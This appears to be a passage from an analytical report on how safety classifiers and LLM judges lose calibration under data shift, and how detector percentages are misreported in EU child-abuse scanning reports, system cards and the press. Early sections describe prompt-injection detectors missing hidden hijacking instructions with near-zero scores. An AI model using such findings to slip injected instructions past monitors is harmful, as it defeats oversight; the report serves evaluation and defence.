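| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% | 40% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% | 15% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% | 3% |

The "harmful" instructions contain scams or misinformation, while the "hijacking" ones only change what the model does, for example by making it answer in another language. Miss rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.97, but the shift in data did not cause all of the misses. The detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in the clean dataset, and all three did better on jailbreak prompts than on the data used to set their thresholds.

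Biswas then measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack, by averaging one minus the score over the missed attacks. A missed attack with a score of 0.005 counts as 0.995. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every combination of detector and attack type except one, which had only four misses and for which he gives no figure.

Most of this result follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if its score is below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, the average confidence that missed attacks are harmless has to be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the threshold in most cases. Even so, a service that sends only doubtful items to human reviewers would not send them these attacks, because the scores are so close to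 zero.

### How rare misses vanish from an average

The paper's best-known figures come from testing the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful instructions in documents. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 over all 838 documents, a level many buyers would accept, but 0.907 over the 60 that contained attacks.

The difference arises largely because attacks were only 7% of the documents. Every attack has a true label of 1, so an ECE of 0.907 on attacks alone means their average score was about 0.09. But even if all 60 attacks had scored 0, they could have added no more than 0.07 to the overall ECE.

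Biswas proves the general version. Suppose a detector misses m attacks among N items, and none of the missed attacks scores above some small number e. The ECE gives each bin a weight equal to its share of all items. If k of the missed attacks fall into a bin of n items, they change the share of attacks in that bin by at most k/n, so their effect on the ECE is at most

(n / N) × (k / n) = k / N

Across all bins, the m misses among N items can account for at most m/N of the ECE. The detector's average confidence on those misses is still at least 1 − e, however many harmless items there are. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 13 attacks among the 838 documents, which can account for at most 0.016 of its ECE. With a hundred times as many documents and the same 13 misses, the limit would be 0.00016.

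The proof is correct, but 0.907 is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks. A program that gave every document a score of 0.07 would be calibrated overall, yet its ECE on the attacks alone would be 0.93. The detector flagged 47 of the 60 attacks, so the 0.907 does not come mainly from misses. Those 47 scored only about 0.12 on average, which was enough to pass a threshold of 0.004, but someone who saw "12%" beside a flagged email would probably ignore it.

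Rare misses hardly affect the ECE because a score near 0 is almost exactly right as a frequency when, for example, 13 of 83,800 documents contain an attack. The ECE doesn't account for the damage from one missed attack, which may outweigh the benefit of thousands of correct verdicts, so a buyer also needs the miss rate. Lek and colleagues offer another measure, the share of all test items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. It shows confident errors on a benchmark, but it would also shrink towards zero if harmful items were rare and the guard handled harmless ones well.

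### Why standard tests look better than real use

Developers usually test a classifier on items they held back from training, but these often come from the same datasets as the training items. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this overstates the performance of classifiers that detect malicious prompts. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. He compared the usual test with a stricter one, in which he left a whole dataset out of training and tested the classifier on it.

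The comparison uses the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. This means the classifier put 0.4% of such pairs in the wrong order in the usual test and 8.8% in the stricter one, about 22 times as many. Across four language models, the AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower in the stricter test. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, so a buyer can't correct a vendor's figure by subtracting a fixed amount.

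One likely reason for the gap is that classifiers learn to recognise datasets. Many of the 18 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label the prompts in a dataset of office emails correctly from their formatting alone. Fomin trained another classifier on the same activations to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. But he does not claim that such shortcuts explain the whole gap, since removing 14 of them barely changed the AUC. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

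Testing on a dataset left out of training only roughly imitates real use. Fomin notes that his test may be too harsh or too lenient, depending on how closely the datasets resemble real traffic, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to a detector. Even so, accuracy on a left-out dataset is better evidence than accuracy on the usual test.

### Judges that meet new kinds of answers

The data that an LLM judge scores change whenever it is used on a new model. Liu and colleagues used the same guard models to judge ten chatbots' answers to jailbreak prompts. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 9.2% for answers from Qwen and 37.3% for answers from Koala. In a table of average WildGuard scores, a difference between two chatbots could therefore reflect differences in WildGuard's errors as well as in the chatbots' safety.

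*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels of answers from four language models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four well-known judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Changing the threshold did not help much. For one judge and one language model, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack (0.5 is chance).

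The title overstates the case, because the researchers had people label only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the four judges would probably have scored much better on a full set of answers. But the choice also makes one result more useful. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful, so counting that judge's flags in this sample would have overstated the number of harmful answers more than fourfold.

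Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some types of request, almost all the judges agreed and were still wrong, so agreement between judges is not a substitute for human labels.

Judges may also go out of date as the models they judge improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to maths and general knowledge questions. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models generally struggled with answers from newer, stronger ones, and retraining on the newer answers helped. The study did not test safety tasks, but safety judges also learn from the answers of models available when they were trained.

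### Fresh labels and recalibration

The most direct remedy is to label some of the new data and reset the threshold. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested this with classifiers that judge an image and a text together. On a new dataset, thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless items flagged, on average, 35% with one underlying model and 34% with another. Resetting the thresholds with labelled harmless items from that dataset lowered these rates to 5.0% and 4.7%, but the classifiers then caught only 13% and 7% of the harmful items. The researchers set and tested the new thresholds on the same harmless items, and they note that the result guarantees nothing about future data.

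Changing the threshold or the temperature doesn't reorder the scores, so neither helps if harmful and harmless items now get similar scores. For example, when Biswas tested for instructions hidden in documents, his three detectors missed between 68% and 100% of the attacks, even with thresholds reset on the harmless documents.

He also tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. With its old threshold, the judge missed 80.5% of the hijacking instructions. A lower threshold could help, because the judge's AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. A developer with fresh labels should therefore measure the AUC first to decide whether to try recalibrating the detector or retrain it.

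When there are no labels from the new data, some precautions help on average. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including the classification of mammograms from different scanners. Averaging the predictions of several models improved calibration on both old and new data. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task when fitting the rescaling. Newer methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily better than simple ones. Improving calibration on new data often worsened it on the original data, so a developer has to decide which matters more. All eight tasks involved images, and these precautions may work less well for text.

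### Monitoring over time

An operator without labeled data can look for changes by watching the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It raises an alarm when the two distributions differ by more than a set amount. In 87% of 800 test runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the data changed and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. When it compared 100 scores at a time, the alarm came about 40 messages after the change on average.

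These tests were easy, because the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but not that the classifier has become less accurate, since scores can also change when harm becomes more common. False alarms were also 5.4 times as common on more varied traffic, unless Leong reset the alarm on similar traffic. Missing a real change is more dangerous than a false alarm. If new attacks score near 0, as the missed attacks did in Biswas's test, their scores resemble those of harmless messages, and the distribution of scores may hardly change.

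Labels make monitoring more informative. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes repeatedly giving an LLM judge the same set of human-labelled items. Because the items and their labels stay the same, a change in the judge's scores means the judge has changed. Such a set would have revealed the unannounced updates to Perspective. But it can't show how well the judge handles new kinds of answers, because it contains none, so people also have to keep labelling recent items.

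Retraining can keep a classifier up to date with gradual changes in the data without new human labels. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week, using its own predictions as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. The method worked because new jailbreaks usually resembled earlier ones, so the detector labelled enough of them correctly for retraining to help. It fails on completely new kinds of attack, because the detector labels them as harmless and is then retrained on those wrong labels.

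### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the score with a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to include the correct label in, say, 90% of cases. This guarantee does not require the classifier to be calibrated.

Suppose a developer has 300 labelled messages. For each one, the developer subtracts the classifier's score for the correct label from 1, so a larger result means a worse mistake. The developer then sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 271st, just over 90% of the way up the list. If that result is 0.7, the set for a new message includes every label that scores at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. A message that scores 0.87 for "harmful" scores 0.13 for "harmless", so its set contains only "harmful". A message that scores 0.6 for "harmful" gets both labels, and the service can pass it to a person.

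The guarantee depends on exchangeability, as Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) state in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. Roughly, this means that the new message could just as well have been one of the 300. The guarantee is also an average over all messages. If 5% of messages are harmful, the sets could leave out the correct label for every harmful message and still include the correct label 95% of the time.

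Leong tested the method on four safety classifiers, aiming for sets that contained the correct label 90% of the time. Before the shift, they did so 88% to 92% of the time, but on reworded harmful prompts the figure fell to between 18% and 40%. A change in labels also contributed to the drop, since all the messages used to set up the method were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. Leong also tried giving more weight to the old messages that most resembled the new ones. On the reworded prompts, this raised one classifier's figure from 40% to 79%, but it improved the other three by less than two percentage points, and there was no sign that it had failed.

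Studies in other fields have found similar failures. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a sudden change in the data. Its prediction sets contained the correct answer close to the target 90% of the time in validation, but between 12% and 100% of the time on later data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), the rate fell from 97% to 22% when models for kidney disease were tested on a new group of patients. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. The paper recommends treating such a fall as a warning that the data have changed. This is sensible, but a hospital can't detect the fall until it knows the patients' true diagnoses.

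Siahkali and colleagues reduced the loss when the data change with a method that needs no newly labeled examples, but the prediction sets became larger. With only two possible labels, a larger set means "harmful or harmless", which is always correct but uninformative.

### Data, date and domain

No method makes a score valid for every kind of data, so anyone who receives a score needs to know which data it was valid for. For any claim about accuracy or calibration, the provider should report how many items the claim is based on, who labelled them, what share was harmful, and whether they came from the same sources as the training data. Fomin's results show how much a difference in sources can matter.

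The provider should also give the date of the test, the period the items come from and the version of the classifier. A detector tested in February 2023 would have had a very different miss rate by November, even if nobody had changed it.

The domain includes the language, the type of text and the rule that defined "harmful". With Biswas's threshold, ProtectAI-v2 wrongly flagged 1% of harmless stand-alone prompts, so a provider could truthfully say that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. But an office that used it to screen documents like those in his test would see it flag 40% of the harmless ones.

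## Detector percentages in official and public reports

EU law lets email and messaging providers scan their users' messages for child sexual abuse if, among other conditions, they report how often their tools make mistakes. The European Commission collects these figures for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. As of December 2026, both are negotiating a permanent law on scanning, so legislators have to use such figures to judge how well the tools work. The Commission's latest report, *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024.

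Providers find known material (images and videos that people have already confirmed as abuse) by turning each file into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and looking it up in a database. New material isn't in any database, so providers need a classifier to find it. Other classifiers rate suspicious conversations for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. The Commission describes this rating as the estimated probability of grooming, but gives no calibration results for any of the eight text tools it lists.

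### The error table

Five providers sent in data. The Commission put their error ratios in one table, along with the way each provider had calculated them.

| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What the provider divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | flags that human reviewers did not confirm, by all flags (hash matching only) |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | account restrictions reversed, by appeals |
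| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | items restored after an appeal, by items acted on |
| Microsoft | none | none | "insufficient" data |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | flags on which moderators took no action, by all flags (new material and grooming) |

The 2024 column does not support a ranking of the companies' tools, although it appears to show that Meta's are over four times as reliable as Google's and that those of Yubo, a social app, are by far the worst. Google counted the mistakes that its reviewers found among the flags, while Meta counted only those that users successfully appealed. If Meta removed a harmless family photo and the user did not appeal, the photo counted as a correct detection. Users appealed only about 5% of Meta's actions in 2024.

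The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) contains Meta's counts for 2022, which allows a comparison of three years.

| Meta | Items acted on | Items appealed | Items restored | Restored, of items acted on | Restored, of items appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.6 million | 29,000 | 3,700 | 0.06% | 12.8% |
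| 2023 | 3.6 million | 254,500 | 11,600 | 0.32% | 4.6% |
| 2024 | 1.5 million | 76,900 | 1,800 | 0.12% | 2.3% |

Between 2022 and 2024, Meta's errors doubled as a share of all items acted on but fell by four fifths as a share of appeals. The ratio that Meta reports was highest in 2023, when users appealed almost nine times as often as in the year before, so it may depend more on how many people complain than on how well the tools work. If Meta's decisions on items nobody appealed were wrong as often as its decisions on appealed ones, it would have made about 35,000 mistakes in 2024 instead of 1,800. The true number is probably lower than 35,000, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the data can't show how much lower.

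Google and Yubo used the same formula, but on different tasks. Google's figure covers only finding copies of images already in a database, and excludes the classifier it uses for new material. Yubo's figure covers tools that classify new images and infer an adult's intent from a chat. The gap between 0.54% and 13% mostly reflects the greater difficulty of Yubo's task.

In 2024, LinkedIn scanned over 22 million images and 2 million videos from the EU and found one abusive image. Its reported ratio of 0% is meaningless because it divides zero by zero. Microsoft made the more honest choice and left its ratio blank, although it had reversed decisions on 34 items. Dividing 34 by Microsoft's EU items for 2024 gives 0.6%, while dividing it by the company's worldwide items for both years gives 0.06%.

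None of the ratios is a false-positive rate, because calculating one would require the number of harmless items each provider scanned. The European Commission warned in 2023 that the providers' approach "does not necessarily reflect the definition of 'false positives' in statistics". The ratios also don't show how much abuse the tools missed.

### What the Commission concluded

The European Commission concluded from these data in 2025 that human reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm what the tools flag. That is true for Google's hash matching. But only Google and Yubo reported the results of human review, and together they account for less than 1% of the items and cases the five companies identified in 2024. Nearly all the rest came from Meta, whose ratio depends on appeals. The conclusion may well be right for Meta too, since Meta also matches known images, but the table doesn't show it.

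The Commission adds that some tools have a false positive rate as low as 1 in 50 billion. The figure is for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash-matching tool, and comes from a researcher's 2019 testimony to the US Congress. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items in 2024. If the figure means one wrong match per 50 billion files, Microsoft should see a wrong match about once in five years at that volume. Yet Google's reviewers rejected ten hash matches in one year. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Google may have used other matching tools, and the PhotoDNA figure doesn't count correct matches to database entries that should never have been there. In an earlier paper, the Commission complained that companies use their own databases of hashes, "built without any public oversight".

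Police records could in principle provide an independent check, but most member states did not tell the Commission how many of the reports they received were suitable for investigation. Belgium gave that number for 2024, but not the total it had received. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, or 19%. That 19% does not measure the tools' precision, the share of flags that are right, because police can have many reasons not to open a case. Sweden explained that several reports can concern the same user and that some describe acts that are not crimes under Swedish law.

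### Yubo's 87% and a study's 92%

The Commission writes that the "accuracy rate" of Yubo's grooming detection reached 87%, meaning that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged cases. In the next sentence, it cites research, a 2025 review of earlier studies written by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, that machine learning can detect grooming with an accuracy of 92%. A reader comparing the two sentences would think that the best methods are five percentage points more accurate than Yubo's.

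Yubo's figure is precision. The review used "accuracy" in its textbook sense, the share of all items that a model classifies correctly, as the Commission notes at the bottom of the page. To see how much precision and accuracy can differ, suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations involve grooming.

| | Tool with 87% precision | Tool with 92% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming conversations flagged | 600 | 920 |
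| Harmless conversations flagged | 90 | 79,920 |
| Precision | 87% | 1.1% |
| Textbook accuracy | 99.95% | 92% |

The tool in the right-hand column catches 92% of grooming cases and correctly classifies 92% of harmless conversations. It finds 320 more cases than the other tool, but moderators would also have to read about 80,000 harmless conversations. A provider would be unlikely to choose it, even though 92% is higher than 87%. The tool on the left misses 400 of the 1,000 cases, which readers cannot tell from its 87% figure. Yubo has not reported how many cases its own tool misses.

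### A 99% precision rate, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate"

On new material, the Commission cites Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software, and writes that Thorn's classifier can run at a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate".

The two percentages have different denominators. A precision of 99% means that 1 in 100 flagged items is harmless. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that the classifier flags 1 in 1,000 harmless items. Whether both can be true at once depends on the base rate, here the share of scanned items that are abuse material. With s for sensitivity (the share of abuse material that the classifier flags), b for the base rate and f for the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

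b / (1 − b) = (f / s) × precision / (1 − precision)

If the classifier is assumed to have a sensitivity of 80%, then b / (1 − b) = (0.001 / 0.8) × 99, or about 0.124, where b is the share of scanned items that are abuse material. That makes b about 11%, so the 0.1% false positive rate and the 99% precision can both be correct only where about one scanned item in nine is abuse material. That might be true of a seized hard drive, but not of a messaging service.

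The material appears to be rare on an ordinary service. Microsoft identified over 26,000 items among the 9.6 billion it processed worldwide in 2024, which is 0.00027%, or about 1 in 370,000. The table shows how a classifier with the same error rates would perform on a billion items.

| Share that is abuse material | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 88 million | 890,000 | 99% |
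| 1% | 8 million | 990,000 | 89% |
| 0.027% | 216,000 | 1 million | 18% |
| 0.00027% | 2,160 | 1 million | 0.2% |

At the lowest share, about 463 of every 464 flagged items would be harmless. To reach 99% precision at that share, the classifier could flag no more than about 1 in 46 million harmless items.

Microsoft's share is only an illustration. It is a worldwide figure rather than an EU one, and it counts only the material Microsoft identified. Hash matching can't find new material, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount. The share could also be higher on other services, which may attract more abuse, or if a provider ran a classifier only on accounts it already suspected. But even in the third row, which assumes a share a hundred times Microsoft's, four in five flags are wrong.

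A more charitable reading comes from a 2023 paper, discussed below, in which the Commission wrote that classifiers for new material can reach 99.9%, "meaning a 0,1% false positive rate". The Commission explained that it was counting false positives as a percentage of flagged messages. By that definition the sentence is correct, though most statisticians would call this share the false discovery rate. In the 2025 report, someone may have changed the 99.9% to 99% without updating the 0.1%. Even under the Commission's own definition, the error rate should be 1%, ten times as high as printed.

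### How Microsoft's 88% travelled

Before Yubo's 87%, the figure usually cited for grooming detection was 88%, for a Microsoft tool called Project Artemis. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported at the launch that the tool looks for patterns typical of people who prey on children, and that a human moderator then decides whether to inform the police. Microsoft had tested it on Xbox chats.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order providers to scan. The accompanying impact assessment described the detection tools as accurate, using the providers' own figures. The European Parliament's committee on civil liberties then asked for a second opinion. In the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Complementary impact assessment* (2023), researchers from a consultancy and several universities found that tools for known material were accurate, tools for new material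 were substantially less accurate, and tools for grooming were worse still. They expected large-scale use to produce high error rates and doubted that the tools could handle languages other than English. They concluded that orders to search for new material and grooming would probably fail the legal test of proportionality.

European Commission staff responded to a draft of this study in their *Comments of the services of the Commission*. They called the tools' accuracy "quite high", cited the 88% figure for Microsoft's tool, and pointed out that companies were already using such tools on a large scale. They also stressed that the percentage refers to flagged messages, not to all the messages a tool checks.

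That clarification is correct, and it matters because someone who took 88% to mean that the tool wrongly flags 12% of all messages would expect billions of false flags, which is absurd. But it does not address the study's objection, which was about volume. At a precision of 88%, a thousand flags include 120 false ones, and a million include 120,000. The number of flags depends on how many messages providers scan and on the false-positive rate, which the Commission did not give for grooming in its reply.

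The Commission's other answer was that a new EU Centre would check reports before they reached the police. This would raise the precision of the reports the police receive, but it would not reduce the number of private conversations that strangers read. The study's researchers also doubted that the Centre could handle the volume.

A factsheet on grooming by the children's charity Terre des Hommes later repeated the figure without its explanation. It describes Microsoft's detection "with an accuracy rate of 88%, before human review" and cites the Commission, so a company's figure for its own product appears as an official one. The same sentence gives a "detection rate" of 85.7% for a tool that looks for people promoting harmful videos, as if the two percentages measured the same thing.

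### The law in December 2026

The rules that allowed voluntary scanning expired on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union could not agree in time to extend them. In July they adopted a replacement, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which applies until 3 April 2028. It does not cover audio or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. A person must confirm new material or grooming before a provider reports it to the police or a child protection organisation.

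Providers must again publish the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of their technologies, starting on 1 February 2027 according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish campaigner's blog post. The regulation's definitions do not include "false positive" or "error ratio". The Commission has to prescribe a standard form, which could define them. It prescribed one for the old rules in November 2024, but the providers did not use it for their 2024 data, arguing that it had come too late in the year.

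The permanent law is still undecided. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable from November, which said at least nine governments want providers to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming. Parliament wants searches to target specific users, require prior approval and cover only known material. A round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats, Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

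Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the Council, has since proposed removing the rules' explicit protection of encryption. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December.

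Supporters of scanning point to its results. The European Commission counts thousands of identified children and millions of removed images in its reporting period, though it admits it can't clearly link convictions to providers' reports. When the old rules were about to lapse, the head of Europol, the EU police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Child rights groups want the permanent law to cover grooming, because stopping it can prevent abuse before any image exists. Supporters can also argue that a false flag does little harm if a trained reviewer dismisses it within a minute, while a missed case may mean years of abuse.

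Opponents object to searching the messages of people who are not under suspicion. The German Bar Association, quoted by Reuter, argues that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because providers carry it out voluntarily. It would allow searches only for known material, on a judge's order and against specific suspects. Breyer, a prominent campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

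In its report, the Commission finds the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the rules are proportionate, but also finds "no indications" that they are not, so both sides can quote it. Given the data in the error table, the lack of indications is weak evidence, because most of the ratios could not have revealed a problem.

The published figures support scanning for known material much better than scanning for new material or grooming. They can't settle the dispute, since a person may reject searching everyone's messages even with a perfect detector, or accept many false flags to protect one child. But the same classifier's flags would be correct far more often if providers searched only the accounts of people under concrete suspicion, because a much larger share of the scanned items would be abuse material. In the table for Thorn's classifier, raising that share from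 0.00027% to 1% raises the precision from 0.2% to 89%.

### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act creates a similar problem for content moderation in general. Under Article 15, online platforms that moderate content automatically must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language, which is useful because a classifier can work well in one language and badly in another.

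Article 15 does not define accuracy or the rate of error. Take the detector from the start of this report, which examined 1,000 messages, flagged 9 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 99 harmless ones. Suppose also that five of the wrongly flagged users appeal and win. The platform could then report any of these error rates:

| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages misclassified | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
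| Share of flags that are wrong | 99 of 108 | 92% |
| Share of flags reversed on appeal | 5 of 108 | 5% |

The last measure, based on appeals, is the easiest to produce because platforms have to process appeals anyway, and it also makes the detector look best. A platform that made appeals harder would lower its reported error rate without changing the detector. The other two measures require people to label a sample of messages, and the first requires them to include messages that the detector did not flag. The Commission has since introduced common templates that make the figures easier to find, but platforms would still need to label messages to calculate the first two measures.

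### A system card's percentages

AI developers publish percentages from automated evaluators in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. In OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, language models graded 6.7% of the updated ChatGPT's answers about self-harm as unsafe. The error rates of these grading models are unpublished.

On the same day, OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations gave another result for the same update. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders scored the new model as 91% compliant with the company's desired behaviour, compared with 77% for its predecessor. The 9% of answers that fell short are not directly comparable with the 6.7% reported as unsafe in the system card, because an answer can fall short of the desired behaviour without being unsafe. The test conversations may also have differed.

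The 91% is the share of ChatGPT's answers to hard test cases about suicide that OpenAI's own graders judged to meet the company's own standard. It does not measure how often ChatGPT responds well to people who mention suicide. The rate in ordinary use is probably higher, because OpenAI chose hard cases. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed with one another on about a quarter of the answers, so even a grader that perfectly imitated one of them would differ from another about that often.

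News reports repeated the figures without mentioning the graders. TechCrunch presented the 91% and the 77% as results of "an evaluation". It also reported that the new model gave "desirable responses" to mental health issues roughly 65% more often than the old one, whereas OpenAI had claimed that responses falling short of its standard had become 65% rarer. If 10% of responses fell short before, a 65% drop leaves 3.5%, so the share of good responses rises from 90% to 96.5%, an increase of about 7%.

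## How non-experts misread percentages

The reporters who misquoted OpenAI's and the Commission's figures made mistakes that doctors, prosecutors and readers of weather forecasts also make. Psychologists have studied these mistakes since the 1970s. Few of their experiments involved safety classifiers, so most of the evidence below comes from medicine, court cases and weather forecasts, where people face the same kinds of percentages.

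### The inverse fallacy

People commit the inverse fallacy when they mistake the chance that a harmful message gets flagged for the chance that a flagged message is harmful. If a detector flags 90% of harmful messages, they assume 90% of flagged messages are harmful. Base-rate neglect is the closely related mistake of giving too little weight to how common something was before the test.

The classic example comes from Eddy's *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982), which examines how physicians use mammograms to decide on a biopsy. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Eddy gave American physicians a base rate of 1% for breast cancer, a test that detects 80% of cancers, and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. About 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive result at around 75%. Among 1,000 such women, 8 of the 10 with cancer would test positive,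 and so would about 95 of the 990 without it, so the correct answer is 8 in 103, or just under 8%.

The physicians' 75% is close to the test's 80% sensitivity, which suggests that they swapped the two probabilities. In a smaller study, summarised on a UC San Diego lecture slide, 24 German doctors gave more varied answers to a similar question. The right answer was about 9%. Eight doctors said 10% or less, eight said between 50% and 80%, and eight said 90%, the sensitivity given in the question.

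### Match statistics in mock trials

A variant of this mistake starts from the false-positive rate. In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) describe an experienced prosecutor who argued that if 10% of people have the culprit's blood type, a defendant who shares it is 90% likely to be guilty. They named this the prosecutor's fallacy. They point out that if every lawyer and one in ten other people owned a briefcase, a man with a briefcase would still probably not be a lawyer. A teacher commits the same fallacy by reasoning that because a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human essays, a flagged student is 99% likely to have cheated.

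In a study of how common the fallacy was, 144 undergraduates read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. The police had caught a suspect nearby, and the students put the chance that he was guilty at 25% on average. They then read that the suspect's hair matched a hair from the mask. Half the students learned that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half learned that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

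Both versions contain the same 2%, but 16 of the 72 students who read about the chance of a match put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, compared with 3 of the 72 who read about the 20,000 people. An answer of 98% is correct for someone who thought guilt was 50% likely before learning of the match. But when the experimenters asked for reasons, some of these students said that 98% followed directly from the 2%.

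Most students made the opposite error and gave the match too little weight. Their average estimate rose from 25% to 63%, but it would have risen to 93% if each student had applied Bayes' rule to their own starting estimate. Eighteen students didn't change their estimate at all. Thompson and Schumann call this the defense attorney's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a match proves nothing because many other people would also match.

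Most people accepted this fallacy when it was written out as an argument. In a second experiment, 73 students read about a detective who was 10% sure that a neighbour had committed a murder, and who then learned that the neighbour and the killer shared a blood type found in 1% of people. The students also read two arguments. The first concluded that the neighbour was 99% likely to be guilty. The second dismissed the blood type as evidence because about 2,000 people in the city had it. Twenty-one students accepted the first argument, 50 accepted the second, and 16 rejected both. By Bayes' rule, the detective should have become 92% sure, but the students' average answer was 28%.

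People often criticise AI-writing detectors for their false flags. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 20,000 honest essays will get about 200 false flags, which is a good reason not to accuse anyone because of a flag alone. But a flag can still be useful evidence. Suppose a teacher already believed, for other reasons, that there was a 10% chance that a particular student had used AI. If the detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and these error rates hold for that student's writing, a flag raises the chance to 91%.

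Later research suggests that people seldom commit the prosecutor's fallacy unprompted. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers on how lay people understand forensic statistics. In two studies that asked people for their own estimates, between 2% and 17% of the answers fitted the fallacy. Far more people accepted the fallacy when researchers showed them a fallacious statement and asked whether it was correct. Thompson and Newman tested 541 online participants in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*. Of those who had seen a likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is its source than if someone else is), 86% accepted at least one such statement. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people agreed because the wording resembled what they had just read. Even so, a head teacher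 who reads a vendor's misleading sentence is in much the same position as those participants.

### A percentage of what?

People can also misread a percentage because they aren't told what it is a percentage of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in five cities what such a forecast means. They could answer that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow, the last of which is what meteorologists mean.

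About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct answer, a percentage of days. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was "30% of the time." Many European respondents considered the correct answer the worst of the three, including one in Milan who said, "A percentage of days is most absurd."

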